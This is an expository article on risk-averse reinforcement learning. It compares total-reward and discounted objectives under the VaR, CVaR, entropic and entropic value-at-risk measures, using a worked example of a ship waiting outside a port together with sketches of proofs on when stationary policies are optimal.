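# Risk-averse reinforcement learning with total rewards and with uncertain rewards

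## Background: decisions over time, returns and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses actions one after another, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The usual goal is to maximise the average total reward. Risk-averse reinforcement learning gives up part of that average to make bad outcomes rarer or milder. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) illustrates risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both pay 50 on average, but most people choose the certain 50.

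Two lines of research apply risk aversion to sequences of decisions. Research on total rewards takes the reward function as given, sums the rewards without discounting until the process stops, and protects against runs in which chance makes the total low. Research on uncertain rewards protects against errors in the reward function itself. Both use the same model of sequential decisions and the same few measures of risk.

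### The decision problem

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some state s, and the decision maker picks an action a. The decision maker then receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to the next state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Costs are negative rewards, so a higher reward is always better.

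A very small MDP has one state and two actions. "Wait" costs 0.2 per step, and after each step of waiting the episode ends with probability 0.1. "Leave" costs 2.5 and ends the episode at once. For example, a ship's captain outside a closed port might pay a daily fee until the port opens, or pay once to go elsewhere. The waiting part of the example comes from *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024); the option to leave is added here.

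A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Under a stationary policy, the action depends only on the current state, as in "always wait". Under a Markov policy, it may also depend on the time, as in "wait five steps, then leave". Under a history-dependent policy, it may depend on the whole past. If the fee varied from step to step, "leave once the fees add up to 3" would be such a policy. Each class contains the one before it, and a policy in any class may also choose actions at random.

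A stationary policy without randomization is enough to maximize the average return, at least in the kinds of problem described here. But with risk-averse objectives such as value-at-risk, there may be no optimal policy that is stationary or deterministic, as Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. This is because someone who wants to keep the loss of an episode below 3 has reason to act differently after losing 2.9 than after losing nothing, even in the same state.

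The return X is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many models discount it by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the sum finite even if the process never stops. Interest and inflation justify this in finance. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that there is usually no such reason to discount in robotics tasks and games, which have an end point instead. The total reward criterion therefore drops the discount and relies on a final state that the process never leaves and that gives zero reward. This requires the MDP to be transient, meaning that under every stationary policy, the expected number of visits to every state except the final one is finite. The port example is transient, with ten expected visits under constant waiting and one under leaving.

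If the ship always waits, the chance that the wait lasts more than n steps is 0.9^n. The wait lasts ten steps on average, so the mean return is −0.2 × 10 = −2, which is better than the −2.5 from leaving. But 28% of episodes last 13 steps or more, and in those the return is worse than −2.5.

### Bad luck and wrong rewards

The cost of waiting varies even though the fee, the odds and the price of leaving are all certain. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard terms aleatory uncertainty for this kind of randomness, which is in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance of the model. The epistemic uncertainty in that paper concerns the transition probabilities, but the distinction applies equally to rewards.

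Repeating the task shows the difference between luck and not knowing the fee. Over a thousand episodes at a fee of 0.2, luck averages out and waiting costs close to 2 per episode. If the fee is instead either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances, and the ship's owner does not know which, waiting costs either 1 or 3 per episode on average. The fee is the same in every episode, so an owner who assumes the wrong one makes the same mistake a thousand times.

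Work on total rewards addresses the first kind of uncertainty, and work on reward ambiguity addresses the second. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) explain in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that the second kind arises often because people estimate rewards from small or contaminated samples, or infer them from a few expert demonstrations.

To study a policy under many possible reward functions, one needs a description of what the policy does that leaves out what it earns. The occupancy vector x provides it. It has one entry for each state-action pair, the expected number of times the policy uses that pair in an episode. In a discounted problem, a use at step t counts γ^t instead of one. The return is the sum, over all pairs, of the pair's reward times its number of uses, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Hence

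E[X] = Σ r(s, a) · x(s, a) = r·x.

In the example, vector entries are in the order wait, leave, and the reward vector is r = (−0.2, −2.5). Always waiting gives x = (10, 0) and a mean of r·x = −2. Leaving at once gives x = (0, 1) and a mean of −2.5. Choosing by a fair coin toss at every step gives x = (10/11, 10/11) and a mean of about −2.45.

A vector x is possible only if, for every state, the uses of its actions add up to the starts in that state plus the arrivals, which here means x(wait) + x(leave) = 1 + 0.9 · x(wait). Any non-negative solution belongs to a policy that, in state s, takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of the entries for s. Ruan and colleagues write the discounted form of this balance as (E − γP)x = p₀, where p₀ holds the probabilities of the starting states, E adds up the entries for each state and P holds the transition probabilities. Finding the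 policy with the best average return then means maximizing the linear function r·x under linear constraints.

The product r·x is only a mean, and x = (10, 0) contains no information about the long waits. The product suits a decision maker who is neutral about luck but worried about uncertainty in r. For this person, r·x is itself uncertain because r is random, while the policy sets x.

### Four measures of risk

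A risk measure turns the distribution of an uncertain quantity X into one number for the decision maker to maximize. X can be the return of an episode or, with uncertain rewards, the product r·x.

**Value-at-risk (VaR)** is a quantile:

VaR_α[X] = sup{ z : P[X < z] ≤ α }.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, give the example of a farmer who asks how large the harvest will be with 90% confidence. The answer is the VaR at α = 10%. For constant waiting, the VaR at α = 20% is −3.2. The return falls below −3.2 when the wait lasts more than 16 steps, which has probability 0.9^16 = 0.185. For any higher threshold, waits of exactly 16 steps also fall below it, which raises the probability to at least 0.9^15 = 0.206, above the 20% limit.

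That figure would be the same if the longest waits cost a thousand times more. **Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)** takes them into account, as the average over the worst share α of cases:

CVaR_α[X] = sup over z of ( z − (1/α) · E[max(z − X, 0)] ).

The supremum occurs at z = VaR_α[X]. A wait continues for another ten steps on average, however long it has already lasted, so one that passes 16 steps costs a further 2 on average. The 20% CVaR of waiting is therefore −3.2 − (0.1853 × 2)/0.2, or about −5.05.

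The **entropic risk measure (ERM)** comes from utility theory and has no quantile in it:

ERM_β[X] = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βX)], with β > 0.

The ERM of X is the sure amount that a person with the utility function (1 − exp(−βt))/β would accept in place of X. At β = 0.001, the lottery ticket with a prize of 1,000 has an ERM of 32.1, compared with a mean of 50. As β falls to zero, the ERM approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the worst possible outcome. For small β, it is close to E[X] − (β/2) · Var[X]. The return from constant waiting has variance 3.6, so this approximation gives −2.18 at β = 0.1, while the exact value is −2.21.

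**Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR)** connects the ERM to the quantiles. Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability of a bad return: P[X ≤ T] is at most exp(βT) · E[exp(−βX)] for every β > 0. If one sets the bound equal to α and solves for T, the result is ERM_β[X] + log(α)/β. Each β thus gives a level that the return falls to with probability at most α, and EVaR is the best of these levels:

EVaR_α[X] = sup over β > 0 of ( ERM_β[X] + log(α)/β ).

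At the same α, EVaR is never above CVaR, and CVaR is never above VaR. For constant waiting at α = 20%, EVaR is −7.68, CVaR is −5.05 and VaR is −3.2.

| Measure | Always wait | Leave at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2 | −2.5 | Wait |
| ERM, β = 0.1 | −2.21 | −2.5 | Wait |
| ERM, β = 0.3 | −2.91 | −2.5 | Leave |
| VaR, α = 20% | −3.2 | −2.5 | Leave |
| CVaR, α = 20% | −5.05 | −2.5 | Leave |
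| EVaR, α = 20% | −7.68 | −2.5 | Leave |

Conventions vary between papers. Marthe and colleagues write the ERM without the minus signs, so a negative β means risk aversion. *RASR* uses α for the parameter of the ERM and states the other measures at a confidence level, so its 90% corresponds to an α of 10% here. Much of the finance literature defines the measures for losses, which reverses the inequalities.

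### Coherence and the scale of rewards

A risk measure ψ is coherent if it meets four conditions, which go back to Artzner and colleagues in 1999. For rewards they read:

- Monotonicity: if X is never above Y, then ψ[X] ≤ ψ[Y].
- Translation: a sure extra amount c raises the value by exactly c.
- Super-additivity: ψ[X + Y] ≥ ψ[X] + ψ[Y], so pooling risks does no harm. For losses the inequality reverses and the name is sub-additivity.
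- Positive homogeneity: ψ[cX] = c · ψ[X] for every c ≥ 0.

All four measures above are monotone, but the popular criterion of mean minus a multiple of the variance is not. A free ticket that pays 0 or 10 with equal chances has mean 5 and variance 25, so the mean minus half the variance is −7.5, which ranks the ticket below getting nothing. This formula is the small-β approximation of the ERM evaluated at β = 1, where the exact ERM of the ticket is +0.69.

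VaR is not super-additive. For example, suppose two independent bets each lose 10 with probability 0.15 and otherwise pay nothing. At α = 20%, each bet has a VaR of 0, so checking them separately by VaR shows no risk. Together, they lose at least 10 with probability 0.28, and the pair has a VaR of −10.

ERM is not homogeneous, and for a user this is the more awkward defect because the choice of units can change the decision. At β = 0.1, waiting is worth −2.21 and beats leaving. If the same costs are expressed in a currency worth a third as much, every figure triples. With β still at 0.1, waiting is then worth −8.73 and leaving −7.5, so leaving is better. Hau and colleagues (2022) prove the general rule, ERM_β[cX] = c · ERM_{cβ}[X]. Tripling the rewards therefore has the same effect on the decision as tripling the risk aversion, and a value of β means little without the units and the typical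 size of a return. ERM does satisfy the weaker condition of concavity, which means that a mixture of two risks is worth at least the same mixture of their separate values.

CVaR and EVaR are coherent, and their α does not depend on units. Hau and colleagues (2023) describe how each can also be read as a worst-case average. CVaR is the lowest mean that reweighting the outcomes can produce when no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. EVaR is the lowest mean when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the reweighted distribution is from the original, may be at most log(1/α). *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) criticizes CVaR because it lacks strong monotonicity, which EVaR has. For example, the CVaR at 20% does not change if only the better 80% of episodes improve.

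### Risk applied once or at every step

In a problem with several steps there is a further choice. Static risk applies the measure once, to the whole return. Recursive risk, also known as nested, iterated or dynamic, applies it again at every step to the value of what comes next. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, give the value of a stationary policy π in the recursive version as

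V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · ψ[V(s′)],

where ψ is the ERM and s′ the random next state.

Recursive and static CVaR can differ greatly. Suppose again that the ship always waits, without discounting, and that we apply CVaR at 20% recursively. Let v be the value with t steps to go. One step earlier, the ship receives a reward of −0.2, and the future is then worth v with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The worst 20% of outcomes are all worth v, so each further step lowers the value by the full 0.2, as if the port would never open. Over an unlimited horizon, the value falls to minus infinity, while the static CVaR of the same policy is −5.05. Su and colleagues (2024) use a chain of this kind to prove that recursive CVaR and EVaR can be unbounded in a transient MDP, contrary to a theorem that Ahmadi and colleagues published in 2021.

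Recursive risk also depends on when the decision maker receives information. Suppose the port authority drew the length of the wait at random on the first day and announced it. The return would have the same distribution, but all the uncertainty would resolve in one step, and the recursive CVaR would be −5.05. A measure that depends only on the distribution of the return is called law-invariant. Static VaR, CVaR, ERM and EVaR are law-invariant, but recursive CVaR is not, so its values are hard to interpret.

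The advantage of recursive risk is time consistency. In discounted problems with bounded rewards, it has an optimal stationary policy, and nobody who follows that policy has a reason to revise it halfway. A static objective can lack this property. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with a 1976 example by Jaquette, in which a person chooses between two gambles at every second step and the discount factor is 1/2. The bold gamble pays 0 or 8 with equal probability one step later, so it is worth 0 or 4 at the moment of choice. The cautious gamble pays 1 immediately and, with probability 0.1, another 8 one step later, so it is worth 1 or 5. The averages are 2 and 1.4, so a risk-neutral person takes the bold gamble every time.

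With recursive ERM at β = 1, the cautious gamble is always better, because it adds 1.05 at each choice and the bold one adds only 0.35. With static ERM at β = 1, the best plan is to take the cautious gamble first and the bold one at every later choice. This plan minimizes the expectation of exp(−X), which for the first choice is 0.509 with the bold gamble and 0.332 with the cautious one. By the second choice, discounting has shrunk the stakes to a quarter, and the expectation is 0.684 with the bold gamble and 0.730 with the cautious one. The bold gamble is now better because the ERM is close to the mean when stakes are small, and the bold gamble has the higher mean. But if the person solved the problem afresh at the second choice, with the same β, they would choose the cautious gamble again and depart from the original plan.

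Without discounting, this conflict disappears for the ERM because it has the tower property, meaning that ERM_β[X] = ERM_β[ERM_β[X | Y]] for any two random quantities X and Y. Applying the measure at every step therefore gives the same number as applying it once at the end, which also makes the ERM suitable for step-by-step computation. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this equivalence for their whole family of measures, which includes CVaR. The waiting ship is a counterexample to that wider claim, because the two ways of applying the measure give −5.05 and minus infinity.

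## Choosing between discounted and total reward

A discount factor and a chance of stopping are interchangeable when only the average return matters, but not when risk matters too. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the reward at step t a weight of 0.9^t. A process that continues with probability 0.9 after each step is still running at step t with probability 0.9^t, so the mean return is the same.

### Discounting compared with random stopping

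Suppose first that the port never opens and the ship waits forever, with a reward of −0.2 per day and a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted return is −0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −2. This return is deterministic, so its ERM is −2 at every β.

In the original example there is no discount, and the port opens with probability 0.1 after each day. The mean is again −2, but the return now depends on how long the wait lasts. Summing over all possible lengths gives

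ERM_β[X] = −(1/β) · log( 0.1 · exp(0.2β) / (1 − 0.9 · exp(0.2β)) ).

| β | Discounted return | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | −2 | −2.21 |
| 0.25 | −2 | −2.68 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −6.06 |

Su and colleagues plot the same comparison in the paper that supplied the waiting example, first released as *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) and published in 2025. The discounted value stays flat as β grows, while the total-reward value falls ever more steeply. The fall is steep because each extra day of waiting is 10% less likely than the day before but, at β = 0.5, weighs 10.5% more in the expectation of exp(−βX). Very long waits therefore contribute almost as much as short ones, and beyond a β of about 0.53 the ERM is minus infinity.

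Leaving costs 2.5, so under discounting the ship should wait however risk-averse its owner is, but with total reward it should leave once β exceeds about 0.2.

Su and colleagues also describe how to convert any discounted MDP into a terminating one by multiplying all its transition probabilities by γ and sending the remaining probability, 1 − γ, to the final state. This preserves every policy's mean return, but not its ERM. For any given path of states and actions, the discounted return is the total reward averaged over all possible stopping times, which removes the risk of stopping early or late. Because the ERM of a random quantity is never above its mean, using a discount factor in place of random stopping can only make a policy look safer than it is.

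### The tower property

The ERM's tower property, ERM_β[X] = ERM_β[ERM_β[X | Y]], has a short proof. Rearranging the definition of the ERM gives

E[exp(−βX)] = exp(−β · ERM_β[X]),

and the same equation holds for X given Y. Averaging that second equation over Y gives E[exp(−βX)] = E[exp(−β · ERM_β[X | Y])]. Taking the logarithm of both sides and multiplying by −1/β yields the property.

For the waiting ship, let Y be the news, after the first day, of whether the port has opened. The value V of always waiting then satisfies

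V = −0.2 + ERM_β[future], where the future is worth V with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.

At β = 0.25 the solution is V = −2.68, the sum of the first day's fee (−0.2) and the ERM of future rewards (−2.48). The equation does not depend on time, so if leaving is better than waiting on the first day, it is also better on the fiftieth.

Past losses do not affect the choice either. The expectation of exp(−βX) is exp(−β · past) times the expectation of exp(−β · future), so money already lost multiplies the expectations for waiting and leaving by the same factor. A stationary policy is therefore enough to optimize the ERM of a total reward, as Su and colleagues prove for transient MDPs with positive and negative rewards.

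Other measures do not decompose in this way. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) cites a proof by Kupper and Schachermayer that the ERM, including its two extremes, the mean and the worst case, is the only law-invariant risk measure with the tower property. EVaR lacks this property, but it is a supremum over ERMs, so a policy that maximizes EVaR also maximizes the ERM at some β, provided the supremum is attained. An optimal policy for EVaR can therefore have the same form as one for the ERM.

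### Why the effective risk aversion shrinks

Discounting interferes with the decomposition. Hau and colleagues show this with two steps, where the return is r₀ + γr₁. The tower property still applies, but the inner term is now ERM_β[γr₁], and γ cannot simply move outside because the ERM is not homogeneous. By the scaling rule from the previous section, ERM_β[γr₁] = γ · ERM_{γβ}[r₁]. The discount factor comes out only if β shrinks. Repeating this at every step gives the equation for the best value at time t:

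v_t(s) = max over a of ERM_{βγ^t}[ r(s, a) + γ · v_{t+1}(s′) ].

The decision maker's risk aversion at step t is therefore βγ^t. It halves about every 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9 and about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99. Because the best action may change as risk aversion falls, the optimal policy generally depends on time.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, calculate how much a stationary policy can lose. In their example, a player enters a lottery every second step, and the prize of 7 arrives one step later. The player has three options each time:

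- Option a costs 1 and wins with probability 0.8.
- Option b is free and wins with probability 0.5.
- Option c pays the player 1 and wins with probability 0.2.

With a discount factor of 0.95 and β = 1, the best plan is to take option c in the first four lotteries and option a in all later ones. This plan is worth about 22.8. The best stationary policy, always taking a, is worth 21.4, and always taking c is worth 15.6. If β were 0.5, option a would be best from the start, so a stationary policy would be optimal.

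Discounting alone causes the switch from c to a. If rewards counted in full and the game had a fixed chance of stopping after each lottery, the player would face the same problem every time. At β = 1, option c is worth 1.22 and option a is worth 0.61, so the player would take c in every lottery.

Time-dependent policies can be manageable. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after finitely many steps, and that for small enough β it is stationary from the start. The result is old, but they found an error in the original proof. Hau and colleagues use the same idea in an algorithm that plans the first T steps with the shrinking β and then follows the risk-neutral policy. The resulting loss in ERM is at most β · γ^(2T) · Δ²/8, where Δ is the range of possible rewards divided by 1 − γ. For the port with a discount factor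 of 0.9 and β = 0.5, this bound is below 0.01 when T = 40.

Keeping β fixed in a discounted problem can produce a worse policy than ignoring risk altogether. Hau and colleagues tested policies on five small problems and scored them by EVaR at α = 10%. In a problem about swimming against a river's current, their method, which shrinks β, scored 303, the same method with β fixed scored 217, and ignoring risk scored 300. In a machine replacement problem, fixing β also did worse than ignoring risk, with −10.00 against −6.53. In the other three problems, fixing β did better than ignoring risk but worse than the full method.

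### Which policies are enough

Su and colleagues collect the results for the main risk measures in a table. It shows the simplest class of policies that is sure to contain an optimal one, if an optimal policy exists:

| Measure of the return | Discounted | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Stationary | Stationary |
| ERM | Markov | Stationary |
| EVaR | Markov | Stationary |
| VaR | History-dependent | History-dependent |
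| CVaR | History-dependent | History-dependent |
| Nested CVaR | Stationary | Stationary, but the value can be unbounded |

A small extension of the port example shows that dropping the discount does not help with CVaR. Suppose a storm causes damage of 10 with probability 0.1 before the ship reaches the port. The owner then chooses between waiting and leaving, and wants the best CVaR at α = 20%.

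After a storm, every outcome belongs to the worst 20%, so only the average of the remaining costs matters. Waiting costs 2 on average and leaving costs 2.5, so the ship should wait. Without a storm, only the worst ninth of outcomes counts toward the CVaR. That ninth averages −6.17 for waiting and −2.5 for leaving, so the ship should leave. Waiting after a storm and leaving otherwise gives a CVaR of −7.25, while leaving in both cases gives −7.5. The two cases differ only in the past, since the state and time are the same. An owner who used the ERM would make the same choice with or without the storm.

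For CVaR, however, the only part of the past that the policy needs is the total reward collected so far, which determines how far the return still is from the threshold z in the definition of CVaR. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) handles static risk measures over a limited horizon by adding the accumulated cost to the state, so that ordinary step-by-step computation works again. The drawback is that the state gains a continuous variable. In the tests by Hau and colleagues, an approximate method of this kind took between 15 and 780 seconds per problem, while their EVaR method took less than 7. The approximate method also achieved the best CVaR in only one of the five problems. One likely reason is that this particular method overestimates the value of the best policy.

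Nested CVaR avoids the extra variable, but it optimizes a different objective. If a return is the sum of five independent rewards, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its static CVaR at α = 10% is −3.9. Its nested CVaR is −8.8, because the nested version adds the CVaRs of the single steps, as if every step had gone badly. In each of the same five test problems, the nested CVaR policy had a worse static CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. In one inventory problem, it scored 0, against 52.3 for the risk-neutral policy. Someone who wants a good CVaR for the whole episode should not use nested CVaR merely because it is easy to compute.

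The recursive ERM that Bahrami and colleagues study also keeps policies stationary under discounting. But it applies the full β at every step, so its value generally differs from the ERM of the discounted return.

### The case for total reward and its limits

Su and colleagues conclude that total reward may be preferable to discounting in a broad range of risk-averse problems. They argue that stationary policies are simple to analyse, interpret and deploy, and that many tasks end naturally and there is no reason to discount their rewards.

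The stronger argument for total reward is that discounting hides part of the risk in a task that ends when a robot reaches its goal or breaks down. A collision on step 80 does as much damage as one on step 1, but discounting gives it less weight and makes the robot less cautious as the episode goes on. Total reward also has the advantage of simpler policies, but that doesn't show it is the right objective, and a discounted policy may need to change its decision rule only a few times.

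Total reward also requires a more accurate model, because the result can depend heavily on the chance of stopping, which people usually have to estimate. If the port opens with probability 0.096 per day instead of 0.1, the mean return from waiting falls only from −2 to −2.08, but the ERM at β = 0.5 falls from −6.06 to −9.48. This sensitivity is partly desirable, since long waits are a real danger for the ship, but it also lets a small error in the estimate change the decision.

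Discounting has a real meaning when money earns interest, because the discounted sum is then the present value of the payments. At an interest rate of 5% per year, a payment of 105 next year is worth 100 today. The shrinking β is also correct in this case, because a gamble over 1,000 in thirty years is a gamble over only 231 in today's money.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, argue more generally that attitudes to time and to risk are separate preferences, and that a model should include both explicitly. In their example, an agent on a grid picks one of six targets at different distances, most of which give one of two rewards with equal probability. The second target gives a reward of 70 or nothing after 4 moves, and the sixth gives 40 or 30 after 12.

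Combining three attitudes to risk (the mean, and the ERM at β = 0.5 and 1.5) with two ways of discounting leads to six different targets. The discounting is either exponential, with γ = 0.8, or hyperbolic, with weight 1/(1 + t), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. Without any discount, the mean favours the fifth target and the ERM favours the sixth at both levels of β, because delay no longer reduces a reward's value. If delay matters to the decision maker, total reward leads to the wrong target here.

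When interest and random stopping occur together, it is best to model them separately. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of ending each month and the interest rate is 1% per month. A single discount factor of about 0.89 would give the right mean but would leave out the risk of ending. One can instead include the 10% chance in the transition probabilities and discount only by 1/1.01. The effective β then halves about every 70 months instead of every 6.

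Third, many people discount because a lower discount factor reduces the variance caused by distant rewards and makes learning more stable, as Moghimi and colleagues point out. With an average-return objective, this trades some accuracy for stability. With a static ERM objective, it also lowers risk aversion in later steps, so someone who tunes γ to stabilize training unintentionally changes the agent's attitude to risk.

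Some problems never end, such as running a power grid or a server. The total reward is then usually infinite or undefined, and the results for transient MDPs do not apply. Discounting keeps the sum finite but gives the distant future little weight. Even with γ = 0.999, a reward at step 6,000 has a weight of only 0.0025. An alternative is to use the long-run reward per step. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) applies a risk measure to the long-run distribution of single-step rewards and proves that this objective has an optimal stationary policy. However, the objective gives the same value to a server that is down for one day in ten and one that is down for one year in ten, because their daily rewards have the same distribution. *Planning and Learning in Average Risk-aware MDPs* (Wang and Delage, 2025) instead extends the average-cost criterion to recursive risk measures, with algorithms for both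 planning and learning.

### Questions to answer before choosing

- Does the process end under every stationary policy? If it can run forever, the choice is between a discounted and a long-run average objective, unless one can rule out the policies that never finish.
- What does the discount factor represent? If it represents interest or a real preference for early rewards, keep it and accept a policy that depends on time. If it represents a chance of stopping, move that chance into the transition probabilities. If it is only there to stabilize learning, evaluate the finished policy on undiscounted returns.
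- How accurate is the estimated chance of stopping? Recompute the value with slightly longer episodes. If the preferred action changes, the estimate needs more data or β needs to be lower.
- Does a regulation or contract prescribe the risk measure? If it prescribes VaR or CVaR for the whole return, the state should include the reward collected so far. EVaR gives a simpler policy and a cautious bound on both measures, but its best policy need not be the best one for either.
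- Can the people or machines that carry out the policy keep track of time or of past rewards? A nurse who follows a printed treatment chart may be able to use only the patient's current condition, and that favours an objective with an optimal stationary policy.

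## Computing a policy when the model is known

Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can find the policy with the best ERM almost as easily as the one with the best average. Su and colleagues show that the three standard methods for MDPs (value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming) need only small changes to do this. All three work with a fixed β, so optimizing EVaR also requires a search over β.

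### The exponential value

Let v(s) be the ERM of the return from state s under a stationary policy that takes action a there. The tower property gives

v(s) = −(1/β) · log Σ p(s, a, s′) · exp(−β(r(s, a) + v(s′))),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The logarithm makes this equation awkward to solve, so Su and colleagues replace v with the exponential value

w(s) = −exp(−β · v(s)).

A higher v means a higher w, so the same policy maximizes both. The exponential value is never positive. It is −1 when v is 0, it approaches 0 as v goes to infinity, and it falls to minus infinity together with v. In terms of w, the equation is linear:

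w(s) = Σ p(s, a, s′) · exp(−β · r(s, a)) · w(s′).

The final state pays nothing more, so its w is −1. Separating it from the other states gives w = Bw − b, with

- B(s, s′) = p(s, a, s′) · exp(−β · r(s, a)) for moves between ordinary states, and
- b(s) = p(s, a, final state) · exp(−β · r(s, a)).

B is the matrix of transition probabilities with each entry multiplied by a weight, which is larger than 1 for costs and smaller than 1 for gains. The exponential Bellman operator for this policy maps w to Bw − b. To optimize, one takes the largest value of Bw − b over all actions in each state, and the result is written L*w. The ERM is v(s) = −(1/β) · log(−w(s)).

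For the ship that always waits, B and b are single numbers, 0.9 · exp(0.2β) and 0.1 · exp(0.2β), and the solution is w = −b/(1 − B). At β = 0.25, B is 0.9461 and b is 0.1051, so w is −1.952, which corresponds to the ERM of −2.68 in the previous section. Leaving ends the episode at once, so its B is zero and its w is −exp(2.5β), or −1.868. This is higher than the w for waiting, so the ship should leave.

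### Assumptions and earlier restrictions

Su and colleagues make four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The MDP is transient, so every stationary policy eventually reaches the final state.
- The transition probabilities and rewards are known. Learning them from samples is a separate problem.
- Every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

An example from Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, shows what can go wrong with infinitely many actions. At each step, a player picks a number u between 0 and 1. The game ends with probability u, and otherwise the player receives u and picks again. At β = 1, a smaller u is always better, and the ERM approaches log 2, or about 0.69, as u goes to zero. But at u = 0 the game never ends and pays nothing, so no choice is best. (A slip in Bertsekas's formula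 makes the limit infinite, but the conclusion is the same.)

The assumption about starting states is made for convenience. Without it, the best policy might have a finite ERM even though some state it avoids has a value of minus infinity, and the proofs would have to treat such states separately.

Rewards may be positive in some states and negative in others, which much of the earlier work did not allow. Patek's 2001 analysis requires a negative reward at every step, while *Optimal stationary policies in risk-sensitive dynamic programs with finite state space* covers only non-negative rewards. Stopping is always the best outcome under the first restriction and always the worst under the second. Adding a constant to every reward to meet either restriction can change which policy is best, because the constant counts once per step and episodes differ in length. For example, adding 0.2 to every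 reward in the port example would give waiting a reward of 0 and leaving a reward of −2.3, so the ship would wait at every β.

Su and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work on total rewards with ERM or EVaR that allows both positive and negative rewards, but Bertsekas had already analysed exponential cost problems with both positive and negative costs in 2016. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) also allows both signs, but it proves that the values exist for stationary policies and only conjectures the rest.

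### Why termination is not enough

A transient MDP always has a finite average return, but its ERM can be minus infinity, because the weights multiply along a path and their expected product can be infinite. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a process stays in a state with probability 1/2 and each visit multiplies the total by 3. The expected number of visits is two, but the expected product is the sum of (1/2)^i · 3^i over all i, which is infinite.

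For the waiting ship, the expected product is finite only if B = 0.9 · exp(0.2β) is below 1, and this requires

β < log(1/0.9)/0.2 ≈ 0.527.

Infinite values also make it impossible to compare policies. In an example by Liu and Koenig, an agent reaches its goal with probability 1/2 on each attempt, and chooses between attempts with reward −1 and attempts with reward −2. At β = log 2, both options have an ERM of minus infinity, although the first gives a higher total reward for any given number of attempts.

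With several states, the condition B < 1 becomes the condition that the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is less than 1. The spectral radius is the long-run rate at which a vector grows or shrinks when it is repeatedly multiplied by B.

For example, suppose the ship pays 2 on odd days and earns 1.8 on even days by renting out its deck, and the port still opens with probability 0.1 after each day. The mean return is −2, as before. At β = 0.25, the entry of B for moving from an odd to an even day is 0.9 · exp(0.5) = 1.484, and the entry for moving back is 0.9 · exp(−0.45) = 0.574. The spectral radius is the square root of their product, 0.852, which gives 0.923. This is below 1, so the value is finite, and the ERM is −2.23.

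Liu and Koenig's condition for finite values requires the value to stay finite when every positive reward is replaced by zero. This case does not meet that condition, because without the rental income the two-day product would be 1.484 × 0.9 = 1.336 and the value would be minus infinity.

Su and colleagues prove that in a transient MDP, a stationary policy has a finite value exactly when the spectral radius ρ of its B is below 1. Starting from any w₀, t updates with the same policy give

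w_t = Bᵗw₀ − (b + Bb + … + Bᵗ⁻¹b).

If ρ is below 1, the first term vanishes and the sum converges to (I − B)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix.

For the converse, the Perron–Frobenius theorem gives a nonzero row vector f with no negative entries such that fB = ρf. Multiplying the sum by f yields (1 + ρ + … + ρᵗ⁻¹) · (fb). If fb is positive, this stays bounded as t grows only when ρ is below 1.

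We still have to show that fb is not zero. If it were, fBᵏb = ρᵏ · fb would be zero for every k. The weights exp(−βr) are all positive, so B and b have zeros in the same places as the original transition probabilities. An episode that started in a state drawn with probability proportional to f would therefore have no chance of ending after any number of steps, which contradicts transience.

Bertsekas's main theorem assumes that some policy has a spectral radius below 1 and that every policy with a radius of 1 or more has an infinite cost from some state. The argument above shows that the second condition holds in every transient MDP, so his theorem already implies that a stationary policy is optimal among Markov policies. Su and colleagues add a condition that is easier to check, because whether an MDP is transient depends only on which transitions are possible. Their result also covers history-dependent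 policies.

### Why a stationary policy is optimal

Let w_t be the best exponential value with t steps to go. Su and colleagues' main theorem is that if w_t does not fall to minus infinity as t grows, it converges to a vector w* that is the only solution of w = L*w, and a deterministic stationary policy attains w*.

The usual proof for discounted problems does not work here because it relies on every update shrinking the largest error in any state by at least the factor γ. In the example with the rented deck, an error of 0.1 in the even-day value produces an error of 0.148 in the odd-day value after one update. The values also do not move steadily in one direction. Starting from −1, the odd-day value goes to −1.65, then −1.11, then −1.66.

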